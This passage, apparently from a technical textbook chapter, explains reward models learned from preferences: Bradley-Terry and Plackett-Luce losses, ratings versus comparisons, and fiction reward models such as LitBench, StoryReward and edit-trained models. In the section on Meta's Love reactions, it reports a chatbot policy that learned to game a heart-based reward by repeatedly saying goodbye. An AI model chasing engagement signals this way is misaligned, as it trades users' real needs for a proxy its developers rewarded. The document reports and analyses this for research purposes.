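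The lack of a fixed zero doesn't affect best-of-*n* sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. It also doesn't change which policy is best in reinforcement learning. Adding *c* to the reward for every answer to a prompt raises the expected reward on that prompt by *c* under every policy and leaves the drift penalty unchanged. The constant can add noise during training if the algorithm compares each reward with an average over many prompts. Comparing each reward with an average over several answers to the same prompt cancels the constant.

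Scores learned from rankings cause problems when a developer compares them across prompts, for instance to filter a collection of stories or to decide whether even the best of four is good enough to show a user. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, report that their best preference reward model scored answers in one benchmark between −33.5 and 2.65. A model they trained on ratings from 0 to 4 mostly gave scores within that range, where 4 still means "perfectly helpful". They therefore recommend training on ratings when the scores will be used to filter data with an absolute threshold.

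Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores of InstructGPT's reward model by one constant, so that answers written by their labellers averaged 0. This puts the scores in a convenient range for reinforcement learning. But the scores for each prompt can still have their own offset, so a positive score doesn't show that an answer is better than one a labeller would have written for that prompt.

A developer who needs a pass mark has to get it from something other than the comparisons. One option is to collect separate yes-or-no labels, as Menick and colleagues did alongside their comparisons for GopherCite. Another is to measure new stories against a reference story for the same prompt, because the difference between two scores is meaningful. If a new story scores 0.5 higher than a published one, the model predicts that 62 per cent of readers would prefer the new story.

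### From pairs to full rankings

A reader with several stories can put them all in order, and the Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry assumption to such rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The reader picks the best story from the whole set, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, a story's chance is its share of the remaining strengths. For *K* stories numbered from best to worst,

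$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r_j}}.$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this product. With two stories, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry. Adding *c* to every score multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same factor, so a full ranking doesn't determine the scores' zero point either.

Stories A, B and C have strengths of 2.72, 1.65 and 0.61. The probability of the order A, B, C is

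$$\frac{2.72}{2.72+1.65+0.61}\times\frac{1.65}{1.65+0.61}\approx 0.55\times 0.73\approx 0.40.$$

The last factor is 1 because only one story is left. A, B, C is the most likely of the six possible orders, but a reader is more likely than not to choose a different one. The reverse order, C, B, A, has a probability of 0.05.

The probabilities of the three orders that place A above B add up to 0.62, the same as in the direct comparison. In general, if the Plackett-Luce model is right, every pair taken from a ranking follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same scores, so a developer can split rankings into pairs and still estimate the right scores. But the pairs aren't independent. Multiplying the three pairwise probabilities gives 0.37 instead of the ranking's 0.40, because three separate comparisons could contradict each other, while the pairs in a ranking are always consistent.

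The model also works with partial rankings. If the reader names only a favourite, the developer keeps just the first fraction, which is 0.55 for story A.

The Plackett-Luce model assumes that the other stories on the list don't affect the relative chances of A and B. This assumption fails when a policy writes near-copies. Suppose a fourth story is almost identical to A and has the same score. Under the model, B's chance of coming first falls from 0.33 to 0.21. But readers who liked B best would have little reason to switch to a near-copy of A, so the new story should mostly take first places from A.

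### How InstructGPT used its rankings

For InstructGPT, labellers rated each of a prompt's four to nine answers from 1 to 7 and then ranked them all. Ouyang and colleagues split the rankings into pairs and trained the reward model on those pairs. A ranking of *K* answers gives *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, or 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. The training set had about 33,000 prompts and roughly ten times as many pairs.

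The first approach shuffled all the pairs together, as if each were separate evidence, and the model overfitted after a single pass through the data. One reason is that each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so it contributes to eight separate weight updates. The pairs also overlap in what they convey, since A beating B and B beating C already implies that A beats C. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine could carry up to 36 bits if they were independent, but the ranking carries at most 18.5 bits because there are only 362,880 possible orders.

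The solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together in a single training example. For each prompt, the loss is the average

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(w,l)}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where the sum runs over every pair in the ranking. The software scores each answer once and reuses the score in all its pairs, so nine answers need nine passes through the network instead of at least 36. The answers also affect the weights only once, in a combined update. Ouyang and colleagues report that the overfitting stopped and that accuracy on validation data was much better. Dividing by the number of pairs gives each prompt the same weight, so a ranking of nine doesn't count six times as much as a ranking of four.

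The reward model was tested on new people by dividing the labellers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The models picked the new labellers' preferred answer 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for labellers in the training groups. Two labellers agreed about 73 per cent of the time, so there was little room for improvement. Most of the prompts asked for generated text, but the figures don't separate fiction from other requests.

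### Strength of preference and ties

A plain comparison doesn't record whether the winner was slightly better or far better. Developers can ask for the strength as well, and the developers of Meta's Llama 2 added it to the loss as a margin *m*:

$$-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l-m).$$

The preferred answer now has to lead by more than *m* before the loss becomes small. With a lead of 1.5 and a margin of 1, the loss for the pair A and C rises from 0.20 to 0.47. If *m* is the same whichever answer a reader prefers, the ideal difference also changes, and σ of the difference no longer gives the share of readers who prefer the winner.

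Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the ordinary loss by *m*, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This has about the same effect as repeating the strong preferences in the data. If one reader thought A much better than B and another thought B slightly better, the loss would be lowest when the predicted probability that A is better is 3/4. The score then reflects how strongly people feel as well as how many prefer each story.

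The margin can also come from ratings. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used scientists' ratings of research hypotheses written by AI systems. It paired only hypotheses rated by the same scientist, so that differences in how generously scientists rate would not affect the comparison, and used the gap between the two ratings to set the margin.

The Bradley-Terry model has only two outcomes, neither of which is a tie. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged labellers to mark answers of similar quality as tied, then left the tied pairs out of training. A developer could keep these pairs by averaging the losses for the two possible verdicts, since this average is lowest when the scores are equal. Without the tied pairs, the model gets no direct evidence that the two answers are equally good, and it may score them differently because of a feature that mattered in other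 pairs but is irrelevant here.

Wang and colleagues did not allow ties, so that labellers would look more closely. They told labellers to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. This is reasonable for factual questions, such as those about photosynthesis, but a model trained on stories labelled this way would learn to prefer short ones, even though its readers might not.

### A million reactions to a chatbot

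Comparisons take time to collect, while chatbot users provide yes-or-no labels for free. In Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, a user can press and hold a reply to add a heart, called a Love Reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict these hearts and used its predictions as a reward.

They chose hearts partly because hearts were linked to users returning. When the share of replies a user hearted on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of that user being active in the second week were 8 per cent higher, compared with 5 per cent for a thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and contented users may be more inclined both to leave hearts and to return.

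The reward model is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, finetuned with cross-entropy on a million replies. Each example included up to ten earlier turns. Only about 0.1 per cent of replies get a heart, so Han and colleagues raised the share to 10 per cent in the training data. By the rebalancing formula for correctness models, this multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of about 0.9 per cent.

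On 5,000 later conversations, a reply with a heart scored higher than one without in about 85 per cent of random pairings. The paired replies came from different conversations, so the model could do well by recognizing when people tend to leave hearts, such as after saying thank you, without being able to tell which of two replies they would like more.

The next test avoids this problem by using the same 10,000 prompts throughout. Han and colleagues computed the average score for each of ten versions of the chatbot's language model and compared it with the change in the rate of hearts when users tried that version. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true figure could plausibly lie between about 0.80 and 0.99, still a strong correlation. None of the ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts.

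They then trained three policies from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three were trained with helpfulness and safety rewards learned from comparisons. Two also had the Love reward, with a weight of 0.1 in one and 0.3 in the other. Each policy answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Measure | No Love reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
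| Mean helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent rise is statistically clear but amounts to only 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. It was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful only for tone and style.

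The helpfulness scores come from a Bradley-Terry model, so they have no fixed zero, and the reported fall in helpfulness of up to 16 per cent means little. The difference of 0.25 is easier to interpret. For two answers to the same prompt, it would mean people preferred the original policy's answer 56 per cent of the time.

The policy with the largest Love reward also learned to end conversations. It overused phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and answered a user who was typing gibberish with one farewell after another. Both policies trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often give one when a pleasant conversation ends.

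The reward model had correctly learned that farewells and hearts go together, but its labels couldn't show whether the farewell had caused the heart or had merely come at the right moment. Comparing two replies to the same message would hold the moment fixed. If the message were a greeting, for example, few people would prefer a reply that said goodbye.

### How much pairing helps

In an appendix, Han and colleagues tested how much worse a reward model does when it learns from separate labels instead of pairs. They took a public dataset from Anthropic in which people had chosen the more helpful of two replies. To make an unpaired version, they randomly kept one reply from each pair and labelled it 1 if people had preferred it and 0 otherwise.

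A model trained on the original pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss was the most accurate at predicting preferences on test pairs. A model trained on the separate labels with cross-entropy was only 3 per cent less accurate. The gap shrank as training went on and became marginal above 100,000 samples.

This result is encouraging for anyone with many yes-or-no labels, but the test was easier than the real task. Each label came from a comparison with a reply that the researchers then removed, so no labeller had to decide whether a reply was good enough on its own. The researchers kept the winner or the loser at random, which gave every prompt an even chance of a 1. Generous readers and easy prompts therefore couldn't distort the labels. Hearts and thumbs have both distortions, and the "bye" problem suggests that they matter. The experiment shows that cross-entropy can learn an ordering from unpaired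 answers when the labels have no offsets.

### Ratings against comparisons

*HelpSteer2-Preference* gives a more direct comparison of label types, because the same people rated and compared the same answers. For each prompt, three to five labellers rated two answers, then said which was better and by how much. Wang and colleagues dropped the 10 per cent of prompts on which the labellers' preferences varied most and the 22 per cent with an average preference close to zero. This left 6,766 pairs for training.

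The preferences mostly followed the ratings, with a correlation of 0.90 between preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, labellers still had a consistent preference 45.5 per cent of the time, so the comparisons picked up differences that the five-point scale missed.

Wang and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each kind of label and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of better and worse answers.

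| Training labels and loss | RewardBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, squared error | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with loss multiplied by strength | 93.7 |

Ratings worked better than plain comparisons, and about as well as comparisons that made good use of preference strength. Using ratings and comparisons together worked best. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues tried turning the ratings into pairs, but this worked less well than asking people to compare answers directly. They suspect that people have different expectations when they rate answers one at a time.

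The study's conditions were unusually favourable to ratings, though. Each labeller rated both answers to a prompt side by side, and the final ratings were averaged over several people, which removed much of the difference in how generously labellers score. A developer who has each story rated on its own by one reader would get noisier ratings. RewardBench also has no category for fiction. It tests general chat, safety, mathematics and code, where labellers can more easily agree on what a 4 means.

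Ratings have also worked better than comparisons in a field closer to questions of taste, the aesthetic quality of images. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes two reward models for aesthetic quality, one trained on human scores and the other on human comparisons, with images from the same set of generators. The developers used each to train an image model, compared the resulting images, and adopted scores as their default. The published comparison is qualitative, so it's hard to know how large the difference was.

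Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical explanation for such mixed results in *Pointwise or Pairwise*. They assume that every answer has a numerical reward, made up of a part the model can learn and an offset that depends only on the prompt. The pointwise method fits the rewards themselves, and the pairwise method fits the differences between rewards for the same prompt. Both use squared error, so the pairwise method isn't quite a Bradley-Terry model.

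Fitting differences removes the error caused by the offsets, and in one constructed case it finds the best answers while fitting the rewards fails. But if the policy's answers to each prompt are nearly all of the same quality, the model learns very little from their differences. It could still learn from the rewards what distinguishes good answers to one prompt from bad answers to another. In simulations with no offset and few informative comparisons, fitting the rewards worked better, but fitting differences overtook it as the offset grew.

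They also ran an experiment with 1,000 prompts, using a small Llama model to generate 1,000 answers to each. They took rewards from three existing reward models and fitted linear scorers to the Llama model's internal features. On new prompts, they measured how far the chosen answer's reward fell below the best available. With 512 labelled answers per training prompt, fitting differences reduced this shortfall by 10 to 24 per cent, depending on the reward model.

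The advantage became statistically clear for all three reward models only at 64 or more answers per prompt. Readers won't rank that many stories for one prompt, and the human datasets described here have between two and nine answers per prompt. Lee and colleagues also took their labels from models that apply the same standard every time. Human ratings vary with the reader and the day, and that variation, which the experiment leaves out, is the main practical reason to prefer comparisons for stories.

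## Reward models trained on preferences between stories

Direct comparisons of stories are slow to collect. Reading two stories of 550 words takes about five minutes, so getting one reader's verdict on each of 40,000 pairs would take more than 3,000 hours. Researchers have therefore mostly used votes on a website, how the stories were written, or a professional writer's edits to infer which story people would prefer. Reward models trained on these inferred preferences go back at least to StoryER in 2022, which *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) lists among earlier reward models for fiction.

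### Votes on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, one user posts an idea for a story, others reply with stories, and readers upvote the ones they like. The forum has more than a million stories. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) turned some of these into 43,827 preference pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. The training stories date from before 2023 and the test stories from 2023 onwards, so the two sets don't overlap. The later dates also make it less likely that the language models being tested were pretrained on the test stories.

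The simplest way to make a pair is to take two stories for one prompt and call the one with more votes the winner. But a story's votes depend on both how many people read it and how much they liked it. If 1,000 people read a story and 5 per cent upvote it, it gets 50 votes. If 400 people read another and 10 per cent upvote it, it gets 40 votes and loses, even though its readers were twice as likely to upvote it.

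Fein and colleagues filtered the data to make the votes more reliable. They removed stories with fewer than 10 votes, since small totals are mostly chance, along with stories under 50 words or over 2,048 tokens. They then dropped pairs in which the gap in votes was less than 25 per cent of the winner's total, so a story with 10 votes can lose only to one with at least 14. These rules reduce random error, but much of it remains. Many of the losing stories are close to the 10-vote minimum, and if two stories each had an expected total of 12 votes, and people voted independently, the totals would differ by four or more nearly half the time.

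To account for exposure, the next filter keeps a pair only if the winner was posted after the loser. Fein and colleagues took this rule from an earlier Reddit dataset, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. A story posted earlier has longer to collect votes, and early votes can bring it more readers, so a later story that still gets more votes has won despite a disadvantage. However, the rule discards every pair in which the earlier story won, including those in which it was plainly better. It may also favour stories whose authors spent longer on them.

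The last filter corrects for length. The longer story won in 65 per cent of the remaining pairs, so a model could have reached that accuracy by always choosing it. Fein and colleagues sorted the pairs into 100 groups by difference in length and removed pairs until the groups were symmetrical. For example, if 80 winners were about 200 words longer than the losers and 45 were about 200 words shorter, they would drop 35 of the 80. After this, length alone doesn't predict the winner. But some readers may have preferred the longer stories for their fuller plots, and balancing removes part of that preference too.

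### Were the filters worth the lost data?

Fein and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on two sets much larger than the 43,827 filtered pairs and tested it on the LitBench pairs. The first set had 395,000 pairs and used the minimum vote count and the vote gap, but ignored posting times. Accuracy levelled off at 65 per cent. The second had 1.03 million pairs and used posting times and the vote gap, but had no minimum vote count and no length balancing. Accuracy levelled off at 70 per cent, and the model strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs. Training on the filtered pairs gave better results than either, with about a ninth as much data as the first set and less than a twentieth as much as the second.

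The two larger sets differ in more than one filter, so the experiment doesn't measure what each filter contributes. The filtered training set also had an advantage, because the test pairs had gone through the same filters. A model that favours long stories is bound to do badly on a test balanced for length, and it would have done better on unbalanced pairs. Even so, the result is good evidence that more raw votes don't make up for bias in how they were collected.

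### How well the vote-trained models do

Fein and colleagues trained two main kinds of reward model. The first is a scalar model, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, that scores each story separately. The second is a generative model that reads both stories and writes "A" or "B" as its verdict. They compared these with zero-shot judges, which are general language models not trained on the task. The judges explained each choice before giving it. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders, because judges often favour a story for its position.

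| Model | Agreement with votes (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 58 |
| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 70 |
| DeepSeek-R1, zero-shot | 71 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, zero-shot | 73 |
| Generative reward model, trained to reason first | 72 |
| Generative reward model, verdict only | 78 |
| Bradley-Terry model, from Llama 8B | 78 |

Training raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from not much better than guessing to five points above the best zero-shot judge, which scored 73 per cent. The comparison was reasonably fair. Fein and colleagues wrote six prompts for the judges, three of which asked directly which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, and chose the prompt for each family of models by its accuracy on 500 training pairs. However, all the judges date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

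With 2,480 pairs, the margin of error on 78 per cent is about 1.6 points. It should be a little wider because the released file includes repeated comparisons, according to *EnGRICH* (2026), which still uses the test.

The table also shows, unexpectedly, that accuracy fell from 78 to 72 per cent when one version of the generative reward model reasoned in writing before its verdict. Fein and colleagues had trained this version to produce reasoning similar to explanations written by GPT-4.1. Larger models with reasoning reached only 74 per cent, while the version without it was about as accurate at 1 billion parameters as at 7 billion. Fein and colleagues suggest that written reasoning adds noise to judgments of narrative quality. They also found that the judges' verdicts were 14.8 per cent more accurate when their explanations discussed plot, but most other features of the explanations made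 little difference.

Another possible cause is that the reasoning came from GPT-4.1, which agreed with the votes only 70 per cent of the time when it judged the stories itself. A model that learns to reason like GPT-4.1 may also learn to reach the same conclusions, which would explain why its result is so close to GPT-4.1's. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4.1's reasoning hurt performance, but leaves open whether a model could learn better reasoning from the votes.

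### What the votes reward

Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs. Winning stories often had a twist or an unexpected joke, while losing ones often felt dry or confused the reader with too many characters. The losing stories were not typically ungrammatical or incoherent. One prompt asked for a story with a twist ending in 50 words or fewer. The winning story describes a singer who steps through velvet curtains, performs to applause and bows, then reaches for the shampoo.

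They also looked for patterns automatically by training a small network to describe the difference between the two stories in each pair using 32 features, only about four of which are active for any pair. They then used a language model to put each feature into words. Winning was associated with inner thoughts and self-reflection, stories that refer to themselves, and witty or darkly humorous dialogue, while losing was associated with sustained first-person narration and long passages of world-building.

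These features alone predicted the winner 61 per cent of the time, well short of the trained reward models, so they leave out much of what those models learned. Fein and colleagues take the features as evidence that the votes reflect writing quality and not just artefacts of popularity. The argument is weaker than it looks, because the network was given only the text of the stories and could not have detected an effect of the author's reputation or the time of day.

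A more basic problem is that nobody on Reddit chose between the two stories in a pair. Someone who upvoted the winner may never have opened the loser, and someone who read both may have upvoted both. Each story has its own group of voters, so differences in how readily they upvote don't cancel out. The gap between the reward model's scores for two stories predicts how likely the first is to have more votes, not what share of readers would prefer it.

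The voters also don't represent readers in general. In an earlier version of the paper, Fein and colleagues cited reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and research finding that people vote partly for personal and social reasons. These details can get lost when others use the dataset. *UniCreative* (2026), for example, uses LitBench to test its own reward model and describes the labels as "expert-annotated".

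### Testing the model on machine-written stories

A reward model used to train a policy has to judge the policy's stories, but LitBench contains only stories written by people. Fein and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. Their Bradley-Terry model scored the stories, and 46 crowdworkers in Britain and the United States compared the highest- and lowest-scoring stories for each prompt, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. The crowdworkers chose the higher-scoring story 56.4 per cent of the time. The 2025 version reported 57 per cent for the higher-scoring story and 41 per cent for the other, and called this a 40 per cent disagreement rate. It also reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

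Fein and colleagues present this as confirmation that the model works on new stories, but the effect is small. It is small even though the study compared the best of 64 stories with the worst, where the difference in quality should be easiest to notice. With only about 460 verdicts, the margin of error would be 4.5 points even if they were all independent, and verdicts on the same pair are not.

The policies may be part of the reason, since stories that one model writes for the same prompt tend to be similar, and readers then have little basis for preferring one. Crowdworkers may also have different tastes from people who visit a forum for amateur fiction. Whatever the cause, a developer shouldn't expect 78 per cent agreement when using a vote-trained model to choose among a policy's stories.

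### StoryRMB and its five criteria

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from stated criteria: coherence, creativity, characterization, fluency and relevance to the prompt. Its benchmark, StoryRMB, has 1,133 prompts with four stories each, and a reward model is right if it gives the preferred story the highest score. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The stories average about 3,000 words, more than five times the LitBench average.

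For 624 of the prompts, language models wrote all four stories. Four other language models then scored each story on the five criteria and overall, which gave four rankings. Xia and colleagues measured how well these rankings agreed with Kendall's tau. Four stories make six pairs, and for two rankings,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{6}.$$

A tau of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. If the average tau between the four judges fell below 0.6 (agreement on about 80 per cent of pairs), human annotators with a background in English ranked the stories themselves, as they did for 230 prompts. For the other 394, the annotators checked the ranking from the judges' average scores and kept it if they couldn't decide.

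Xia and colleagues began with 600 prompts, each with one story by a user of r/WritingPrompts and three by language models. They assumed that the human story was the best and asked annotators to confirm it. They dropped the 91 prompts for which the annotators were unsure, and the human story was the preferred one in the remaining 509. Annotators therefore seem never to have judged a machine-written story better. This is surprising because the human stories were amateur fiction, and being asked to confirm an answer may have influenced the annotators.

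People therefore ranked the stories from scratch for only a fifth of the prompts. The labels for machine-written stories are probably close to what language models would choose by themselves. When Xia and colleagues used a common method of scoring stories with a language model, it picked the preferred story for 94 per cent of the prompts with only machine-written stories, but for 54 per cent of those with a human-written one.

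Each prompt is also grouped by the criterion on which the preferred story's score most exceeds the average of the other three. For example, a prompt counts as a test of creativity if the preferred story scores 9 for creativity, the others average 6, and no other criterion has a gap close to 3 points. When the gaps on several criteria are within half a point of each other, the prompt goes to the one with the largest lead over the second-best story. Creativity is the largest group, with 292 prompts, and relevance is the smallest, with 136.

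### Building preference pairs without readers

To train their own model, StoryReward, Xia and colleagues needed far more pairs of stories than they could have people check. They first paired human stories with machine-written ones and labelled the human story as preferred. The model trained on these pairs was right on fewer than 30 per cent of the StoryRMB prompts, barely better than guessing. They think the surface differences between human and machine prose were so obvious that the model could pick the human story without learning anything about quality.

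They then built about 100,000 pairs in which the differences were less obvious.

| Method | Pairs | Preferred story | Rejected story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readership on Douban, a Chinese website | 6,000 | The one with more readers | The one with fewer readers |
| Rewriting | 30,000 | A human story | A language model's altered version |
| Continuation | 10,000 | Machine-written, with human text as a guide | Machine-written, without the guide |
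| Automatic labels | About 50,000 | The one a language model judged better | The other one |

The Douban stories had no prompts, so Xia and colleagues paired stories from the same genre or the same author's column and had GPT-4o write a premise that could have led to both. These are the only pairs with any record of what readers did, but they have the exposure problem that LitBench's timing rule addresses. A story's readership could be due to its age or a popular subject as easily as to its quality.

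The two stories in a rewritten pair are mostly the same. A language model might change only the ending, so that it no longer fits what came before. But some of the published prompts for this step ask for improvements, such as more poetic prose or more of the characters' inner conflicts, and the altered story is still labeled "rejected". That label could make sense if language models tend to overwrite, but it assumes that the human original is better. Xia and colleagues checked this assumption on 20 examples, and checked the assumption behind the continuation pairs on another 20.

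### StoryReward's results

They finetuned a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with about 8 billion parameters, on these pairs and compared both models with existing reward models and zero-shot judges.

| Model | Preferred story chosen from four (%) |
|---|---|
| QRM, general reward model | 14.9 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B, general reward model | 32.7 |
| ArmoRM, general reward model | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, zero-shot | 53.5 |
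| Gemini 2.5 Pro, zero-shot | 56.8 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 66.3 |
| StoryReward, from Llama | 61.4 |
| StoryReward, from Qwen | 75.0 |

The 75 per cent is not comparable with LitBench's 78 per cent, because choosing one story from four is harder than choosing one from two. If its errors were independent, a model would need to prefer the right story in about 91 per cent of pairs to choose it from four 75 per cent of the time.

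General reward models did badly, some worse than random guessing, mainly because they tended to prefer machine-written stories to human ones. Length-matched pairs of writing are also hard for them. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that scalar reward models averaged 52.7 per cent accuracy on such pairs, against 50 per cent for guessing.

StoryReward's advantage was largest on prompts with a human story, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that it lagged on those without one. It may therefore have partly learned to recognize human writing. About 45 per cent of the prompts include a human story, which is always the right answer. A perfect detector of human writing that guessed on the rest would score about 59 per cent, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro scored, without assessing story quality. Xia and colleagues found one sign that StoryReward favours human writing, which is that the stories chosen by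 the Qwen version had more very short and very long sentences than the benchmark's preferred stories, a pattern typical of human prose.

To see what each kind of pair contributed, they removed one kind at a time and replaced it with an equal number of pairs matching a larger language model's story with a smaller one's. Average accuracy fell from 75.0 to 73.9 per cent without the Douban pairs, 72.8 without the continuations and 69.9 without the rewritten stories. Accuracy on the creativity prompts fell by 8 to 11 points in each case. But removing either the Douban pairs or the continuations raised accuracy on coherence by at least 4 points, so the human material didn't improve accuracy on every measure.

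The best evidence that StoryReward can do more than detect human writing comes from a test with no human stories. A Llama model wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts. Two people independently ranked all 16, and a third settled their disagreements. Xia and colleagues then compared reward models in pairs, checking which model's top-scoring story people had ranked higher. Against five general reward models, the Qwen version of StoryReward picked the higher-ranked story 68 to 75 per cent of the time and the lower-ranked one 14 to 26 per cent of the time. Xia and colleagues left out GPT-4o and the other zero-shot judges, which had been StoryReward's strongest competitors on the benchmark.

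### Professional writers' edits

Both approaches compare whole stories that may differ in plot, characters, humour and style at once. Comparing a passage with its edited version is much narrower. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on LAMP, a set of 1,282 passages of fiction and non-fiction that language models wrote and professional writers then improved. The edited passage counts as preferred to the original. The writers made about eight edits per passage and scored its quality from 1 to 10 before and after editing.

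In one passage, a narrator sits in a parked car in heavy rain, waiting for a phone call. Among other changes, the writer removed a clause in which the rain drums in time with the narrator's heart. The score rose from 3.3 to 7.0, although the events were the same.

The two versions share a prompt, a subject and most of their sentences, so a clever premise or an early posting time can't explain why one is better. They differ mostly in sentence-level craft, including clichés, ornate description and narrators explaining feelings that the scene has already made clear. Votes are a poor measure of this craft, because a story with a good twist can get upvotes despite its clichés. Edits also show exactly where the text was weak and what would have been better. Chakrabarty and colleagues used this information to train a second model that finds weak phrases and rewrites them.

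The best reward model started from ModernBERT-Large, a small model designed to represent text rather than generate it. It learned to predict which of two passages was the edited one and what scores the writers gave single passages. These two tasks produced 4,000 examples from 1,000 training passages. Training on both worked better than training on either alone, as Wang and colleagues also found when they combined ratings with comparisons for chat.

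For testing, Chakrabarty and colleagues assembled the Writing Quality Benchmark, 4,729 comparisons from five datasets. Their model averaged 74.3 per cent accuracy. Among the zero-shot judges, OpenAI's o3 averaged 64.3 per cent and GPT-4o averaged 40.9. GPT-4o did worst when comparing a published author's paragraph with an AI version that had the same content, and chose the author's only 7.5 per cent of the time.

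The average overstates the edit-trained model's advantage, though, because the model scored 99.8 per cent on those author-against-AI pairs, where an AI detector called Pangram scored 100. Without that dataset, the model averages 67.9 per cent and the detector 56.2, so the model has learned more than how to detect machine writing.

### Asking professional writers to check the scores

Chakrabarty and colleagues then used the reward model for best-of-*n* selection. GPT-4o and a Llama model wrote 100 drafts of literary fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. The editing model produced 20 revisions of each draft, and the reward model scored them. Nine professional writers, recruited through leading creative-writing programmes, ranked each draft against a random revision and the highest-scoring revision, without seeing the scores. Three writers judged each set.

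The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, the random revision 2.09 and the draft 2.26. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing the right revision, since a random one was only slightly better than the draft. (Revisions that scored below the draft had already been thrown out, so the random ones had some help from the reward model too.)

Overall, the writers' preferences matched the model's 66 per cent of the time, rising to 72.2 per cent when the scores differed by more than a point. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring version only 55 per cent of the time when the gap was half a point or less, and 80 per cent of the time when it was more than three points. A developer can therefore ignore small differences in score and mostly trust large ones. The LitBench study reported no similar breakdown for its scores.

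When Chakrabarty and colleagues applied the writers' edits to a passage one at a time, the model's median score rose by 0.2 with each edit, even though the training data contained only passages with no edits or all of them.

This method limits what a model can learn. An editor can cut a cliché from a 300-word passage but can't give the story a better idea, and the passages are too short to test an ending. Every training example also began as machine writing, so the model had no examples of excellent prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues tried to fix this by adding 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, each assigned a score of 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative-writing students, each assigned 7.5. The retrained model gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9 and gave language models working from short prompts 4.8 to 6.6. Part of that gap comes from the assigned scores, which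 trained the model to give all published human writing at least 7.5.

### Popularity, criteria and craft

If these reward models measured the same quality, a model trained on one kind of preference should do reasonably well on the others. Fein and colleagues tested their vote-trained model on the five datasets in the Writing Quality Benchmark, so it can be compared directly with the edit-trained model.

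| What the test compares | Trained on edits (%) | Trained on votes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Published author against AI version | 99.8 | 50.2 |
| *New Yorker* stories and AI stories, ranked by experts | 80.6 | 47.2 |
| AI passages and their edited versions, ranked by writers | 72.6 | 47.8 |
| Award-winning author against student's imitation | 67.3 | 66.8 |
| AI responses, chosen by visitors to a website | 51.0 | 53.8 |

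The vote-trained model is close to chance on everything except the comparison between two human writers, where it does as well as the edit-trained one. Fein and colleagues note that these tests mostly use edited drafts and machine-written text, while their model learned from whole stories by people. That is a fair explanation, but a reward model has to score a policy's output, which is machine-written. The edit-trained model, by contrast, is at chance on the choices of ordinary website visitors. On StoryRMB it picked the preferred story 24 per cent of the time, which is also no better than guessing. Stories of 3,000 words may be too different from the short passages it learned from.

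Votes measure popularity with one community, which depends partly on humour, surprise and the appeal of the idea. Edits measure how well people with professional training judge the sentences to be written. StoryRMB measures how well a story meets five named criteria, although language models did much of the judging. StoryReward's training pairs add a strong assumption that human writing is better.

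The right choice depends on how the candidate stories differ. If a policy's four stories about the brothers and the boat tell much the same events in different words, an edit-trained model is probably the best guide. If the stories have different plots and endings, an edit-trained model has little relevant training, and StoryReward has the most direct evidence in its favour, since people's rankings of machine-written stories supported its choices. In either case, the developer should have the intended readers compare a few dozen pairs of the policy's own stories before relying on the score.

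## Reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing

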